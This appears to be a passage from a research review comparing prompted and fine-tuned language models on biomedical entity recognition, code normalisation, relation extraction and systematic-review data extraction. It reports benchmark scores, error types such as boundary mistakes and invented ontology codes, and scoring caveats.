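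Hou and colleagues' abstract states that a substantial fraction of apparent errors came from outdated or ambiguous benchmark labels. Four medical experts had reviewed a sample of wrongly answered questions from nine question-answering data sets. In one case the expected diagnosis was "PFAPA syndrome" (a disorder of recurrent fevers), and GPT-5 had given the more specific "Adult PFAPA syndrome". Extraction corpora also have debatable labels, as the reannotation of the NCBI corpus by online workers showed, but the experts reviewed no extraction items, so their review did not measure how many of GPT-5's apparent errors on diseases come from such labels. For entity recognition, Hou and colleagues recommend keeping trained extractors for the bulk of the work and using GPT-5 to judge ambiguous cases and suspected annotation errors.

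### Boundary, type, omission and spurious errors

An F1 score does not show how a model failed. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Multi-Domain Low-Resource In-Context NER*, Mu, Ning and colleagues (2025) divide recognition errors into wrong boundaries, wrong types, omissions and spurious mentions (those the text does not justify).

Chen and colleagues counted errors on the 960 disease mentions in the NCBI test set. The best prompted result was 512 exact matches (53%), while a BioBERT model trained on the corpus had 863 (90%). The other categories are hard to interpret. LLaMA 2 without examples had 148 correct and 812 "missing" mentions, which add up to 960, so "missing" includes names the model found but with the wrong boundaries. BioBERT had 111 wrong entities and 269 boundary issues, but its F1 of 0.892 follows from 863 correct and 111 wrong answers, so the boundary issues can't be additional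 wrong answers.

Scoring the same output by exact and relaxed matching gives a clearer estimate of boundary errors. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, did this for published Japanese case reports annotated with 113 categories. The best prompted model, Google's MedGemma, had a relaxed F1 of 0.337 and an exact F1 of 0.218. Both scores have the same denominator, so about 35% of the names that passed the relaxed test had the wrong boundaries. In one error, a fine-tuned model split a single annotated tissue name meaning "superficial dermis" into "dermis", labeled as a tissue, and "superficial layer", labeled as a spatial term. Two trained BERT models reached 0.836 and 0.841 under relaxed matching, so most of MedGemma's deficit came from omissions, spurious names and wrong categories rather than boundary errors.

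Type errors seem to be the smallest source of error when the categories are few and familiar. In *GLiNER-BioMed*, Yazdani, Stepanov and Teodoro (2026) tested OpenBioLLM-70B, a large biomedical language model, both on finding and labelling names itself and on labelling only the type of names that annotators had already marked.

| Corpus | Finds and labels names (F1, %) | Labels given names (F1, %) |
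|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 68.3 | 98.6 |
| BioRED | 49.9 | 96.1 |
| CADEC (patients' forum posts about medicines) | 26.4 | 32.6 |
| All eight corpora | 36.3 | 78.6 |

Yazdani and colleagues counted any overlap as a match, so boundary errors did not lower the scores in the middle column. The low scores there mainly reflect names the model missed and names it marked but the annotators did not. On CADEC, 86% of the entity-type errors came from labelling adverse drug events as symptoms. Nausea caused by a drug is both, so the correct label depends entirely on the annotation guidelines.

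Boundary errors matter more once a model has learned the conventions. Lv and colleagues fine-tuned a model with nine billion parameters on a Chinese medical corpus and sorted its 641 wrong answers:

| Error | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary, right type | 252 | 39% |
| Wrong boundary and wrong type | 166 | 26% |
| Right boundary, wrong type | 84 | 13% |
| No overlap with any marked name | 139 | 22% |

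About half of the boundary errors were off by no more than two tokens. These counts leave out omissions because they cover only what the model returned. Xi and colleagues also found that boundary mismatches caused most errors with GPT-4o on the RareDis corpus. They ran a separate prompt for each type of entity, which may have left less room for type errors. By contrast, *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found that on news text, wrong types were the largest class of error for a fine-tuned LLaMA model, at 38%, while 46% of a BERT model's errors were omissions. Neither model returned a name that was absent from the text.

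A limit on output length can cause some of the errors. A model that lists names uses output tokens for each one, and the list stops when it reaches the limit. Han and colleagues first ran their fine-tuned models with a limit of 900 tokens. Depending on the model, 79 to 87 of the 433 test sentences reached the limit, and those sentences contained about half of all the names. For all but the smallest model, recall was 0.57 to 0.59 on those sentences and 0.91 to 0.94 on the rest. The BERT models label the text in place, so they have no such limit.

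Asking for character positions also causes errors, because language models process tokens rather than single characters. Where the reference was "corneal", one of the models Epron and colleagues tested gave positions that selected "less co". Larger models have the same difficulty. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on hospital discharge summaries and measured a recall of 9% when the model had to give positions. Recall was 45% when the model gave each name and specified which occurrence, and a program found the position.

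### Small specialised recognisers

Yazdani and colleagues' GLiNER-BioMed is an alternative to prompting a model or training a new one for each corpus. The user supplies the entity types as ordinary words, such as "disease" or "drug". The model computes a vector (a list of numbers that represents meaning) for each type and for every stretch of up to 12 words in the passage, then scores how well each stretch matches each type. It can therefore look for a type it was never specifically trained on, as a prompted model can, but it cannot return a name that is not in the passage. The larger versions have about half a billion parameters, fewer than one-hundredth as many as OpenBioLLM-70B.

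The recogniser's training data came largely from the bigger model, OpenBioLLM-70B. Software first picked out noun phrases in biomedical texts, so OpenBioLLM-70B only had to assign their types, which it does well. A smaller model trained on its answers then labelled most of the passages. Without examples from the test corpora, the recogniser reached an average F1 of 59.8%, compared with 36.3% for OpenBioLLM-70B and 48.6% for UniNER, the best generative model in the comparison. A second version, trained further on ten labelled passages per corpus, reached 70.4%.

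The comparison used relaxed matching and did not include GPT-5 or any other leading commercial model, so these figures cannot be compared with GPT-5's 0.691. After full training on each corpus, the recogniser scored 88.1% on BC5CDR and 86.2% on the NCBI corpus under exact matching, a few points below the best trained systems. Someone with a labelled corpus would therefore identify disease names more accurately with a small trained model than with a prompted GPT-5, and could run the small model on a single graphics card. Without a labelled corpus, the choice is less clear, and it is worth testing both on a sample of the papers in question.

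### From a name to an identifier

Normalisation requires an identifier for each entity, such as D008687 for metformin, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the model. Whether this works depends partly on the vocabulary. A gene symbol such as HMOX1 partly reflects the gene's name, but identifiers in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of signs and symptoms, look like HP:0001337 and give almost no clue to their meaning. As *From memorization to generalization* explains, a model can get such a code right only by reproducing the exact sequence of tokens. If it has not memorised the sequence, the basic procedure still produces one likely digit after another, and the result looks like a real code. An earlier version of the paper (2025) cites an accuracy of 8% for GPT-4o on HPO identifiers.

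Born and colleagues measured how often newer models do this, using 272 hospital discharge summaries rather than papers, and SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. In one test, they gave three models the marked names and asked only for the codes.

| Model | Correct code | Real code, but not the reference one | Code not in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
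| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

The last column is the most reliable, because checking it requires only the list of valid codes. The middle column follows from the published accuracies and depends on the reference standard. Much of that standard came from a commercial program sold by the company where Born and colleagues work, and they acknowledge that this favours their system. A model that chose a slightly broader concept than the program did would be counted in the middle column, so the true rate of wrong concepts is probably lower than the column shows.

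Some codes in the last column are real but come from versions of SNOMED CT maintained by other countries or by companies. GPT-5.2 also often gave codes from LOINC, a vocabulary of laboratory tests. For "MCV", the average volume of a red blood cell, it sometimes returned the LOINC code for that measurement and sometimes the code for maximum tumour size. All three models gave the most non-existent codes for short abbreviations from blood tests. Retired codes made up 3% to 5% of the output when the models worked from memory.

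A database lookup removes almost all of the fabrication. A program converts the name to a vector and fetches the vocabulary entries with the most similar vectors. The model then picks one of them. The prompt in *Training-Free BioNEL-RAG* (2026) contains the name, the sentence it appears in and a list of candidates. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* describes a version for HPO with 20 candidates per term. When Born and colleagues gave the models five candidates, GPT-5.2 returned no invalid codes, and each Claude model returned one.

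The test shows that a lookup prevents invented codes, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. For Claude Opus 4.6, F1 fell from 61% to 23% when the model used the lookup instead of its memory. Yet the paper's other measure, the average overlap between the text assigned to each concept and the reference, rose from 9% to 15%. The lookup may well have lowered accuracy for some names, because a model cannot pick the right entry if it is not among the five candidates, and a search on three letters such as "MCV" could easily miss it.

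A check after extraction can also catch invented codes. SNOMED CT codes end in a digit calculated from the others. In most of Born and colleagues' tests without a lookup, more than 99% of the malformed codes failed that calculation. For any vocabulary, a program can search for the returned identifier and reject it if there is no match. To catch a real but wrong code, the program has to fetch the entry's official name and show it beside the name from the paper, so that a person can see, for example, that "maximum size of a tumour" does not match "MCV".

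### When only the concept matters

Many users need the concept rather than the exact span, so a shortened name such as "p21ras" is often enough for them. Exact matching therefore overstates the errors that matter to them, but MedGemma and OpenBioLLM-70B still scored poorly when any overlap counted. Hou and colleagues attribute the remaining gap in GPT-5's scores largely to imprecise boundaries. If they are right, the 21.8-point gap on diseases would shrink considerably for these users, but confirming this would take more than a single exact-match score.

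Repetition also helps, because a paper usually mentions its main disease many times and the model has to find it only once. If a model finds 70% of mentions and its misses are independent, it will overlook a concept with three mentions less than 3% of the time. In practice the misses are not independent, since a model that misses an abbreviation once will probably miss it again. Repetition also doesn't help with a side effect that appears only in one row of a table. A single spurious name, however, is enough to add a false concept to the record.

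Some boundary errors change the concept, as when "type 2 diabetes" becomes "diabetes", and users can't see the loss in a database that stores only identifiers. Lost qualifiers are therefore still a concern for users who need concepts, and wrong identifiers are a bigger one. Much of the normalisation can be done by search instead of from the model's memory. Of the 2.3 million mentions in Yazdani and colleagues' training data, 1.5 million had labels that an ordinary search matched exactly to a name in the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of biomedical vocabularies, although some labels matched several entries. A model or person then has to decide only when the search returns several entries or none.

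## Extracting relations between entities

In relation extraction, a model can be wrong about whether the text links two entities, the type of link, or its direction. Given the phrase "dexamethasone-induced hypertension", a model could miss the link, record that dexamethasone treats hypertension, or record that hypertension acts on dexamethasone.

This invented sentence, in the style of the metformin abstract, contains most of the difficulties: "In patients who also took aspirin, metformin raised HO-1, may have lowered TNF-α and did not change IL-6." (TNF-α and IL-6 are proteins involved in inflammation.) Its five entities make ten pairs, but it states only one relation without qualification.

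| Pair | What the sentence supports | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin, HO-1 | Metformin increases HO-1 | Reversing the direction |
| Metformin, TNF-α | A possible decrease | Recording the decrease as established |
| Metformin, IL-6 | No change | Overlooking "not" and recording an effect |
| Aspirin, HO-1 | Nothing | Recording a link because both names appear |

Direction is the least tested of the three. BioRED originally had no labels for it, so a "positive correlation" between the gene SAA and MAP kinases (enzymes that relay signals in cells) did not show that SAA activates the kinases. *Enhancing Biomedical Relation Extraction with Directionality* adds direction labels in a new version, BioREDirect. Its two annotators agreed on 90% of the labels in their practice abstracts, but each of the other 950 abstracts went to only one annotator, so nobody independently checked most of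 the direction labels. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores quoted in the paper leave direction out, and so does the main test of prompted models on this corpus.

### One pair at a time, or all at once

In that test, Mraz and colleagues used BioREDirect's 400 test abstracts, which contain 6,036 relations. They marked the entities in advance, so the models only had to identify the relations between them. The four models came from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families and had 26 to 35 billion parameters. All four are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The prompt described each relation type in terms taken from the annotation guidelines, gave a few solved examples, and included an instruction to extract only relations stated explicitly in the text. Mraz and colleagues ran every model with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that some models write before they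 answer.

Mraz and colleagues compared two designs. In the pairwise design, the model receives the abstract with two entities marked and outputs a relation type or "None", so an abstract with five entities needs ten calls. In the joint design, the model receives all the entities and lists every relation in one call. The researchers also tried a compromise in which each call covers a small group of entities and every pair appears in at least one group. With five entities in groups of three, four calls are enough. When groups gave different answers for a pair, the researchers kept the majority answer and dropped ties.

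The pairwise design found more of the relations but also returned more false ones. If A acts on B and B acts on C, it often recorded that A acts directly on C. The joint design tended to return only the most prominent relations, so it missed many in crowded abstracts. It also used much less computing, by a factor of up to 25. Groups of five gave results between those of the two designs.

| System | Related pairs, F1 | Pairs with the right type, micro-F1 | Pairs with the right type, macro-F1 |
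|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B, pairwise | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B, joint | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| PubMedBERT, trained on the corpus | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The two prompted rows show the highest micro-F1 and the highest macro-F1, which came from different models and designs, both with reasoning switched on. The best earlier few-shot result, from DeepSeek-V3, was a micro-F1 of 0.34.

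PubMedBERT, a BERT model trained on PubMed text, was better than the prompted models at finding pairs of related entities. When it found a pair, it chose the right type of relation about three-quarters of the time, compared with about two-thirds for the prompted models.

### Why the two averages disagree

By micro-F1 the trained model wins clearly, and by macro-F1 it loses. The scores for each type explain the reversal.

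| Relation type | Relations in the test set | Gemma 4 31B, joint | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 2,759 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Positive correlation | 1,751 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Negative correlation | 1,192 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cotreatment | 172 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Bind | 136 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Comparison | 13 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Conversion | 13 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Associations make up 46% of the relations, so the trained model's large lead on them has the most effect on micro-F1. The prompted model scores higher on the three rarest types, which together make up less than 3% of the relations but count as much in macro-F1 as the three most common types.

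Most of its macro-F1 advantage comes from conversion. The trained model got none of the 13 conversions right. Without that row, the average of the remaining six scores is 0.49 for Gemma and 0.54 for PubMedBERT, so the trained model leads again. Thirteen relations out of 6,036 decide the comparison, and Mraz and colleagues themselves warn that scores on such rare types are unstable. (The average of all seven Gemma scores is 0.52. The published 0.45 follows if an eighth type, drug interaction, counts as zero, although the test set has no examples of it.)

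Prompting is a reasonable first choice for a rare, clearly defined relation such as conversion, because a prompted model can work from a definition, while a trained model learns little from a few labelled examples. For positive and negative correlations, which are common in the literature, the trained model was better by either average.

### Specific answers to vague evidence

"Association" is the label for a relation without a clear mechanism. Gemma and Qwen often replaced it with a positive correlation, a negative correlation or binding. Mraz and colleagues call this over-interpretation, because the model records how one thing affects another when the text links them only in general terms. The trained model had seen thousands of the annotators' decisions and had learned when they used "association".

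In some cases the annotators may have been too cautious. Mraz and colleagues cite an abstract about three molecules: SNHG15, a long RNA that does not code for a protein; miR-18a, a microRNA (a short RNA that suppresses genes); and the protein CXCL13. The annotators labelled all three pairs as associations. The model chose more specific relation types, which lowered its score.

For SNHG15 and miR-18a, the model's label, "bind", is better supported than the expert annotation. The abstract contains the words "SNHG15 was found to bind to miR-18a", and the researchers had confirmed the interaction with a laboratory assay.

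The relation between SNHG15 and CXCL13 is harder to label. According to the abstract, silencing SNHG15 raised CXCL13, which Mraz and colleagues take as evidence for a negative relation. The proposed mechanism is that SNHG15 sequesters miR-18a. But if miR-18a suppresses CXCL13, silencing SNHG15 should free miR-18a and lower CXCL13. The abstract also reports that SNHG15 and CXCL13 were both overexpressed, which fits a positive relation. One of the abstract's statements is probably an error, and "association" is the only label that holds whichever one is wrong.

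Mraz and colleagues suggest that the gap between prompted and trained models may therefore be smaller than the scores indicate. That is plausible, but they do not report how many of the 2,759 associations have a more specific relation in the text. *Integrating deep learning architectures for enhanced biomedical relation extraction*, which describes a trained system for BioRED, also notes that the corpus's relations are skewed towards a few types and may not be specific enough. Even so, the prompted models did worse than the trained ones on positive and negative correlations, which are much more clearly defined.

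### Genes and diseases in full papers

Abstracts leave out many of the relations in a paper. *BioTriplex* (Collins, Fytas and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 100 full papers in which a biologist marked genes, human diseases and 21 types of relation between them. The discussion sections contained more than twice as many relations as the abstracts. Discussions also repeat earlier findings, so the biologist labelled each item as background or as a result of the study. Without that label, a program could count a finding cited in ten papers as ten separate findings.

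A second annotator independently marked the discussion sections of 25 papers. The two annotators agreed at an F1 of 0.91 on genes, 0.91 on diseases and 0.71 on the phrases that express relations.

To test models, Collins and colleagues supplied the gene and the disease and asked for the type of relation as a multiple-choice question.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
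| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five examples | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| BioBERT, trained | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Claude found the most relations, but more than half of the labels it returned were wrong. Collins and colleagues attribute the prompted models' low precision to their assigning too many labels to each pair of entities. Fine-tuning a much smaller model on 70 papers made it more selective.

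BioTriplex has its own vague label, "relation undefined", for links that the text does not specify. The test set contains 23 of them, and neither GPT-4 nor Claude got any right when given five examples. Even the fine-tuned model had an F1 of only 0.19. The corpus also separates mutations that cause a disease from those merely associated with it, a distinction that matters when looking for the disease's genetic basis. Claude scored 0.65 on associated mutations and 0.17 on causative ones, but the second score is based on few examples, since the whole corpus has only 29 mentions of causative mutations and the test set contains only a fraction of those.

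Another label marks text that reports the absence of a relation, and would preserve a negative finding like the one about IL-6. The test set has only one example with this label, too few to show how well any model handles negation.

### Drugs and chemicals

Scores for extracting drug and chemical relations vary widely because some tests require the model to do more of the task than others. *Exploring transformer models* (El janah, Nachid-Idrissi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sentences with both entities already marked, so they only had to choose the type of relation. Average F1 scores were 84 to 90 out of 100 for fine-tuned models and 37 to 54 for prompted models. On ChemProt, LLaMA 3 8B scored 77 when prompted with one example, compared with 93 for the best fine-tuned model.

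The prompted models were small and old by 2026 standards, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. GPT-5 has since outperformed GPT-4o on ChemProt, but not on drug interactions. The test was also easier than it looks. For chemicals and proteins, and for pairs of drugs, "unrelated" was not an answer option, so the models never had to decide whether a relation existed. On gene–disease sentences, where they did have to decide, LLaMA 3 often marked unrelated pairs as related. Mistral confused chemicals that raise a protein's activity with those that lower it, which reverses the meaning of the record.

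Brokman, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs*, gave GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B only the text, without examples from the corpora. The models had to find the entity names, pair them and choose the type of relation.

| Corpus | Best prompted model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
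| ADE (drugs and side effects, single sentences) | GPT-OSS-120B | 76.7 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals that induce diseases) | GPT-OSS-120B | 52.1 | 48.5 | 50.2 |
| Drug interactions | GPT-OSS-120B | 36.2 | 53.3 | 43.1 |
| ChemProt | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.9 | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| BioRED | o1 | 30.8 | 18.6 | 23.2 |

GPT-OSS-120B is about 15 times the size of LLaMA 3 8B, but it scored less than half as high on ChemProt because it also had to find the names and the related pairs. A trained system that did the whole task scored 69, which is 39 points more than GPT-OSS-120B. Brokman and colleagues caution that researchers calculate F1 for this task in incompatible ways, but differences in scoring can't explain a gap that large.

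Some of the errors are boundary errors carried over from entity recognition. One model linked methamphetamine to "methamphetamine-induced psychosis" where the standard has "psychosis", and the relation was counted as wrong. Recall also fell as the number of relations in an abstract rose, as it did with Mraz and colleagues' joint design. Brokman and colleagues found that many apparent false positives looked like correct relations that the annotators had missed, but they did not count these, so the true precision is higher than the table shows by an unknown amount.

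### Tests against database curators

Database curators must decide what a paper contains and whether its evidence is good enough to record. Several recent tests use their decisions as the reference standard.

*CGBench* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) tests language models against ClinGen, a resource in which expert panels judge whether a gene causes a disease and whether a genetic variant is harmful. In one task, a model received a full paper, a gene, a disease, ClinGen's rules and 13 solved examples, and had to list the experimental evidence and sort it into ClinGen's 13 categories. Over 336 test cases, GPT-4o's categories had a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.79. The reasoning model o4-mini reached a recall of 0.84. The curators recorded 1.3 pieces of evidence per case on average, while GPT-4o listed 2.3 and o4-mini 3.4. Some of the extra pieces may be real experiments that the curators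 left out because they thought them unimportant.

A second task asked whether a paper met a given ClinGen criterion. Curators answered yes in 43% of the test cases and GPT-4o in 66%. GPT-4o correctly classified 80% of the cases that met the criterion but only 44% of those that did not. The over-interpretation seen with single sentences also occurred with whole papers.

The explanations were weaker than the labels. For cases where GPT-4o had chosen the right type of evidence for a variant, Queen and colleagues asked another model whether GPT-4o's explanation matched the curators'. It matched in 49% of cases, and in 70% when the prompt included 30 examples. The judging model was imperfect, with an F1 of 0.74 against a manual review.

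To extract findings about a genetic variant, a model must first work out whether the paper covers that variant. Saadat and Fellay (2026), in *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, gave models a paper and a variant, with its standard names, and asked whether the laboratory experiments showed that the variant damages the gene's function. The models failed to match the variant to the paper in 26% to 30% of cases, partly because researchers write the same change in many ways, such as "R158W mutant". In those cases the models gave no verdict, as Saadat and Fellay intended, because a result attached to the wrong variant could mislead a diagnosis.

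When o4-mini found a match and reached a verdict, it agreed with the curators 96% of the time. The published figures imply that about 90% of those cases showed damage, so always answering "damaging" would have scored about 90%. The harmless variants are a more informative test, and o4-mini got 83% of them right, compared with only 37% for the non-reasoning GPT-4o-mini. Counting the failed matches and undecided cases, o4-mini gave the right verdict for about six in ten papers. Each model agreed with the curators on the strength of the evidence only about a third of the time. Strength depends on details such as the controls used in the experiment, which are often in figures or supplementary files.

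The Gene Ontology (GO) is a standard vocabulary of gene functions. *GOFlowLLM* (Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) turned the GO curators' flowchart for microRNAs into a series of yes-or-no questions and had an open-weight model, QwQ-32B, answer them for each paper. The answers lead to one of three entries: the microRNA silences a gene, silences it by blocking protein production, or silences it by destabilising the gene's messenger RNA. Curators reviewed the entries for 60 papers and accepted 52 (87%). All eight errors were in the two entries that specify a mechanism, usually because the model misread a result from qRT-PCR, a method that measures the amount of RNA.

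The reviewers could see the model's reasoning, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it. They also looked only at papers for which the system had produced an entry, so the 87% measures precision, and recall is unknown. GO does not accept entries extracted by language models without manual review.

Green and colleagues also compared the system with existing GO entries. It reproduced 34 of 42 entries made since 2022 but only 25 of 110 older ones. GO had introduced a more specific term in late 2021, and when curators rechecked ten of the older papers under the current rules, they accepted nine of the system's answers. An evaluator using only the older entries would have judged the system wrong about three times out of four.

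The highest scores come from Yin, Leung and colleagues (2026), who tested seven models on 406 papers about 180 genes linked to congenital heart disease in *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction*. Measured against CHDgene, a curated database, overall accuracy was 97.6% for Grok-4, 94.0% for GPT-5 and 87.7% for GPT-4o. But they pooled the answers from all the papers about a gene and counted a field as correct if any one of them matched, so wrong answers alongside a correct one were not penalized. Under that rule, a model that is right on 80% of papers would score 96% on genes with two papers, if its errors were independent. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that reliability on a single paper may be lower.

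Models can also check entries that curators have already made. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* describes a test on CIViC, a database of cancer variants, in which models compared each claim with its source paper. The best one, a small open model fine-tuned for the task, was right 89% of the time. Reviewers who reread only the flagged entries, less than 20% of the content, could catch more than half of the errors but would miss the rest.

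## Extracting study data from full papers

An annotator labeling an abstract marks whatever the text contains, but a systematic reviewer starts with a form and has to find the one right value for each field in a paper of ten pages or more. That value may be in the text, a table, a figure or a supplement, and the paper may give several versions of it or none.

Suppose a reviewer of the metformin trial needs the number of patients behind the 24-week result in the metformin group. The abstract gives only the 60 patients randomised. In the full paper, a flow chart lists 54 who finished the trial, and a footnote to the results table gives 58 for the main analysis, which kept four patients who withdrew after their first follow-up visit. All three numbers are correct, but only 58 belongs in the field. Other items need arithmetic. Many papers report a standard error (SE) instead of a standard deviation,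 and the reviewer has to convert it:

SD = SE × √n

With a standard error of 0.12 and 58 patients, the standard deviation is 0.91. A model that enters 0.12 as the standard deviation makes a serious error, even though it copied the number from the right row.

*meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a system for automating whole reviews, reports similar mistakes. The system took values from the wrong table, picked the wrong primary endpoint (the main outcome a trial set out to test), and confused the analysis of everyone randomised with the analysis of patients who followed the protocol. It also could not reliably read figures, supplementary files or complex tables spanning several pages.

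*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in 133 fields for each prostate cancer trial. Each field's definition specifies the statistic, population, group, time and unit. Even so, about 18% of the numeric values in the system's output did not appear on the cited page, presumably because the system had calculated them or read them off a plot.

### Stated, scattered and judged items

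Data items differ in how much work they demand, and three kinds cover most of them.

| Kind of item | What the extractor has to do | Example from the metformin trial |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Copy a value that the paper gives plainly in one place | The dose, 1,000 mg twice daily |
| Scattered | Choose between values in different places, or combine them | The number of patients analysed at 24 weeks |
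| Judged | Apply a rule to what the paper reports | Whether the withdrawals could have biased the result |

The same field can be stated in one paper and scattered in another, because some researchers report more clearly than others.

In *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on six items from each of ten papers on simulations of the COVID-19 epidemic. Three items were stated in the paper, such as the place the simulation covered. The other three were judgements about how the simulation handled people's behaviour, for example whether it allowed for resistance to public health measures. The researchers graded these on a six-step scale from "no mention" to full modelling and analysis. GPT-4 got 28 of the 30 stated items right and 15 of the 30 judged ones.

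Those scores are close to a best case for the model, because Mahmoudi and colleagues rewrote the prompts up to six times using the same ten papers. Even with the final prompts, GPT-4 graded compliance with health measures correctly in only one of the ten. In six of the nine errors, it reported that the paper addressed compliance when the researchers had found no mention of it, which resembles the over-interpretation of vague relations in abstracts. The items that required judgment were also harder for people. The two researchers at first disagreed on 11 of them, compared with 6 of the items stated in the papers.

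### The neuroimaging benchmark

Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, tested newer models on a wider range of items. They had four models extract 22 variables from each of 91 articles from 2025 about AI systems that analyse brain scans. Three reviewers had already extracted the same data for a published review. For the benchmark, two reviewers checked every entry against the articles, and a third settled the remaining differences.

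The models received one prompt, with no solved examples and their reasoning modes off. Their input was only plain text, without figures or table layouts. Sulaimanov and colleagues sorted the variables into three levels of complexity. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly after software had standardized known abbreviations and number formats.

| Model | Simple (7 variables) | Medium (8 variables) | Complex (7 variables) | All 22 |
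|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 89.3% | 63.3% | 15.5% | 56.4% |
| Sonar Pro | 88.9% | 54.9% | 12.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.9% | 52.3% | 8.5% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.6% | 47.0% | 2.7% | 46.5% |

The simple variables, such as the year or the type of AI, had a short list of possible answers. The medium ones included the type of scan and the source of the data. The complex ones included the sample size, which is often scattered across the article, and how closely the article followed reporting checklists, which requires judgement. Sulaimanov and colleagues conclude that the simple variables are ready for automation but the complex ones still need expert extraction.

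The lowest scores may not reflect poor extraction. Every model scored 0% on one complex variable, the main performance metric, which is the reported figure for how well an article's AI system worked. But when the researchers compared the answers by meaning, the models had found the right metric in 89% to 98% of the articles. The answers differed from the reference in form. For example, one might give a decimal and the other a percentage, or one might list a single result and the other results for several patient groups. Some answers also included a few words about how the researchers had tested the system.

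Counting those answers as correct would give each model 81 to 89 more correct answers. Accuracy on complex variables would rise from 3–16% to roughly 15–30%, and overall accuracy by about four percentage points.

Other variables probably have the same problem. The models matched the journal's name in only 29% to 34% of articles, although it is usually printed on the first page. They matched the type of validation, listed as internal or external, in only 1% to 3%. Random guessing would do far better, so the models must have answered in a different form or by a different rule from the reviewers. Sulaimanov and colleagues report a comparison by meaning only for the performance metric, so their results don't show how often the models misread the articles for the other variables.

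Some gaps between models are more informative because all four were scored the same way. Gemini gave the right sample size for 57% of the articles and GPT-5.2 for 4%. Sulaimanov and colleagues attribute this to Gemini being better at telling the size of the main patient group from other numbers in an article. Gemini also matched the reviewers on the risk of data leakage (information from the test data reaching the AI system during training) in 81% of articles, and GPT-5.2 did so in 26%.

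Omissions were rare. Of 2,002 items, Claude answered "not reported" for 26 that the reviewers had found, and GPT-5.2 did so for 101. The remaining errors were all counted as wrong answers, a category that includes both misattributions and correct answers in the wrong form. The researchers did not measure fabrication.

### Similar models, scored by meaning

Two of the same model families did much better in a test on knee surgery studies. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on extracting 48 fields from each of eight studies of children and adolescents whose repaired knee ligament had failed. A surgical resident graded each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and accepted different wording if the meaning was the same.

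Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 fields (82%). The published counts imply that each model on its own was fully correct on about 85%, compared with 47% and 56% in the neuroimaging benchmark.

The grading allowed differences in wording but required complete answers. A mean without its range, or a count without its percentage, counted as only partially correct if the study reported both. Both models did best on study characteristics such as the author and year, getting every field right, and worst on details of the repeat operation, getting 69% right.

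Scoring by meaning is probably the main reason for the higher figures, but the tests also differed in other ways. In the knee study, GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning set to high, and the fields mostly described patients and operations rather than the quality of a study's methods. The sample was also small, at eight papers, and the resident who graded the answers had helped prepare the reference standard.

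### Numbers from clinical trials

Several tests have found that numbers, which meta-analyses depend on, are harder to extract than descriptions. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, used a published review of 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia to build an extraction system. GPT-4o drafted a description of each of the review's 67 variables from the protocol and the extraction manual, then improved the descriptions by comparing its answers with the reviewers' data. On trials held back from this process, GPT-4o extracted 72.6% of fields correctly.

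The team then reran the review's search and tested the system on five newer trials. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while o3, a later reasoning model given the same instructions, reached 75.3% (74.2% on numeric fields and 81.7% on text fields). Of the fields that reviewers had filled in, o3 got 74.9% right, gave a wrong value for 18.6% and left 6.5% empty. The insomnia reviewers had obtained part of their data by writing to the trials' investigators, so some of the errors may not be due to the model.

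Kataoka and colleagues also had GPT-4o extract 16 items from each of ten psoriasis trials from an earlier study. When the model extracted all the items at once, it got 84.4% right. It found the number of patients randomised in all ten trials but the number analysed in only two. The researchers then had it extract four items at a time and look again for anything it had reported as missing. Accuracy rose to 96.3%, and the number analysed was right in nine trials.

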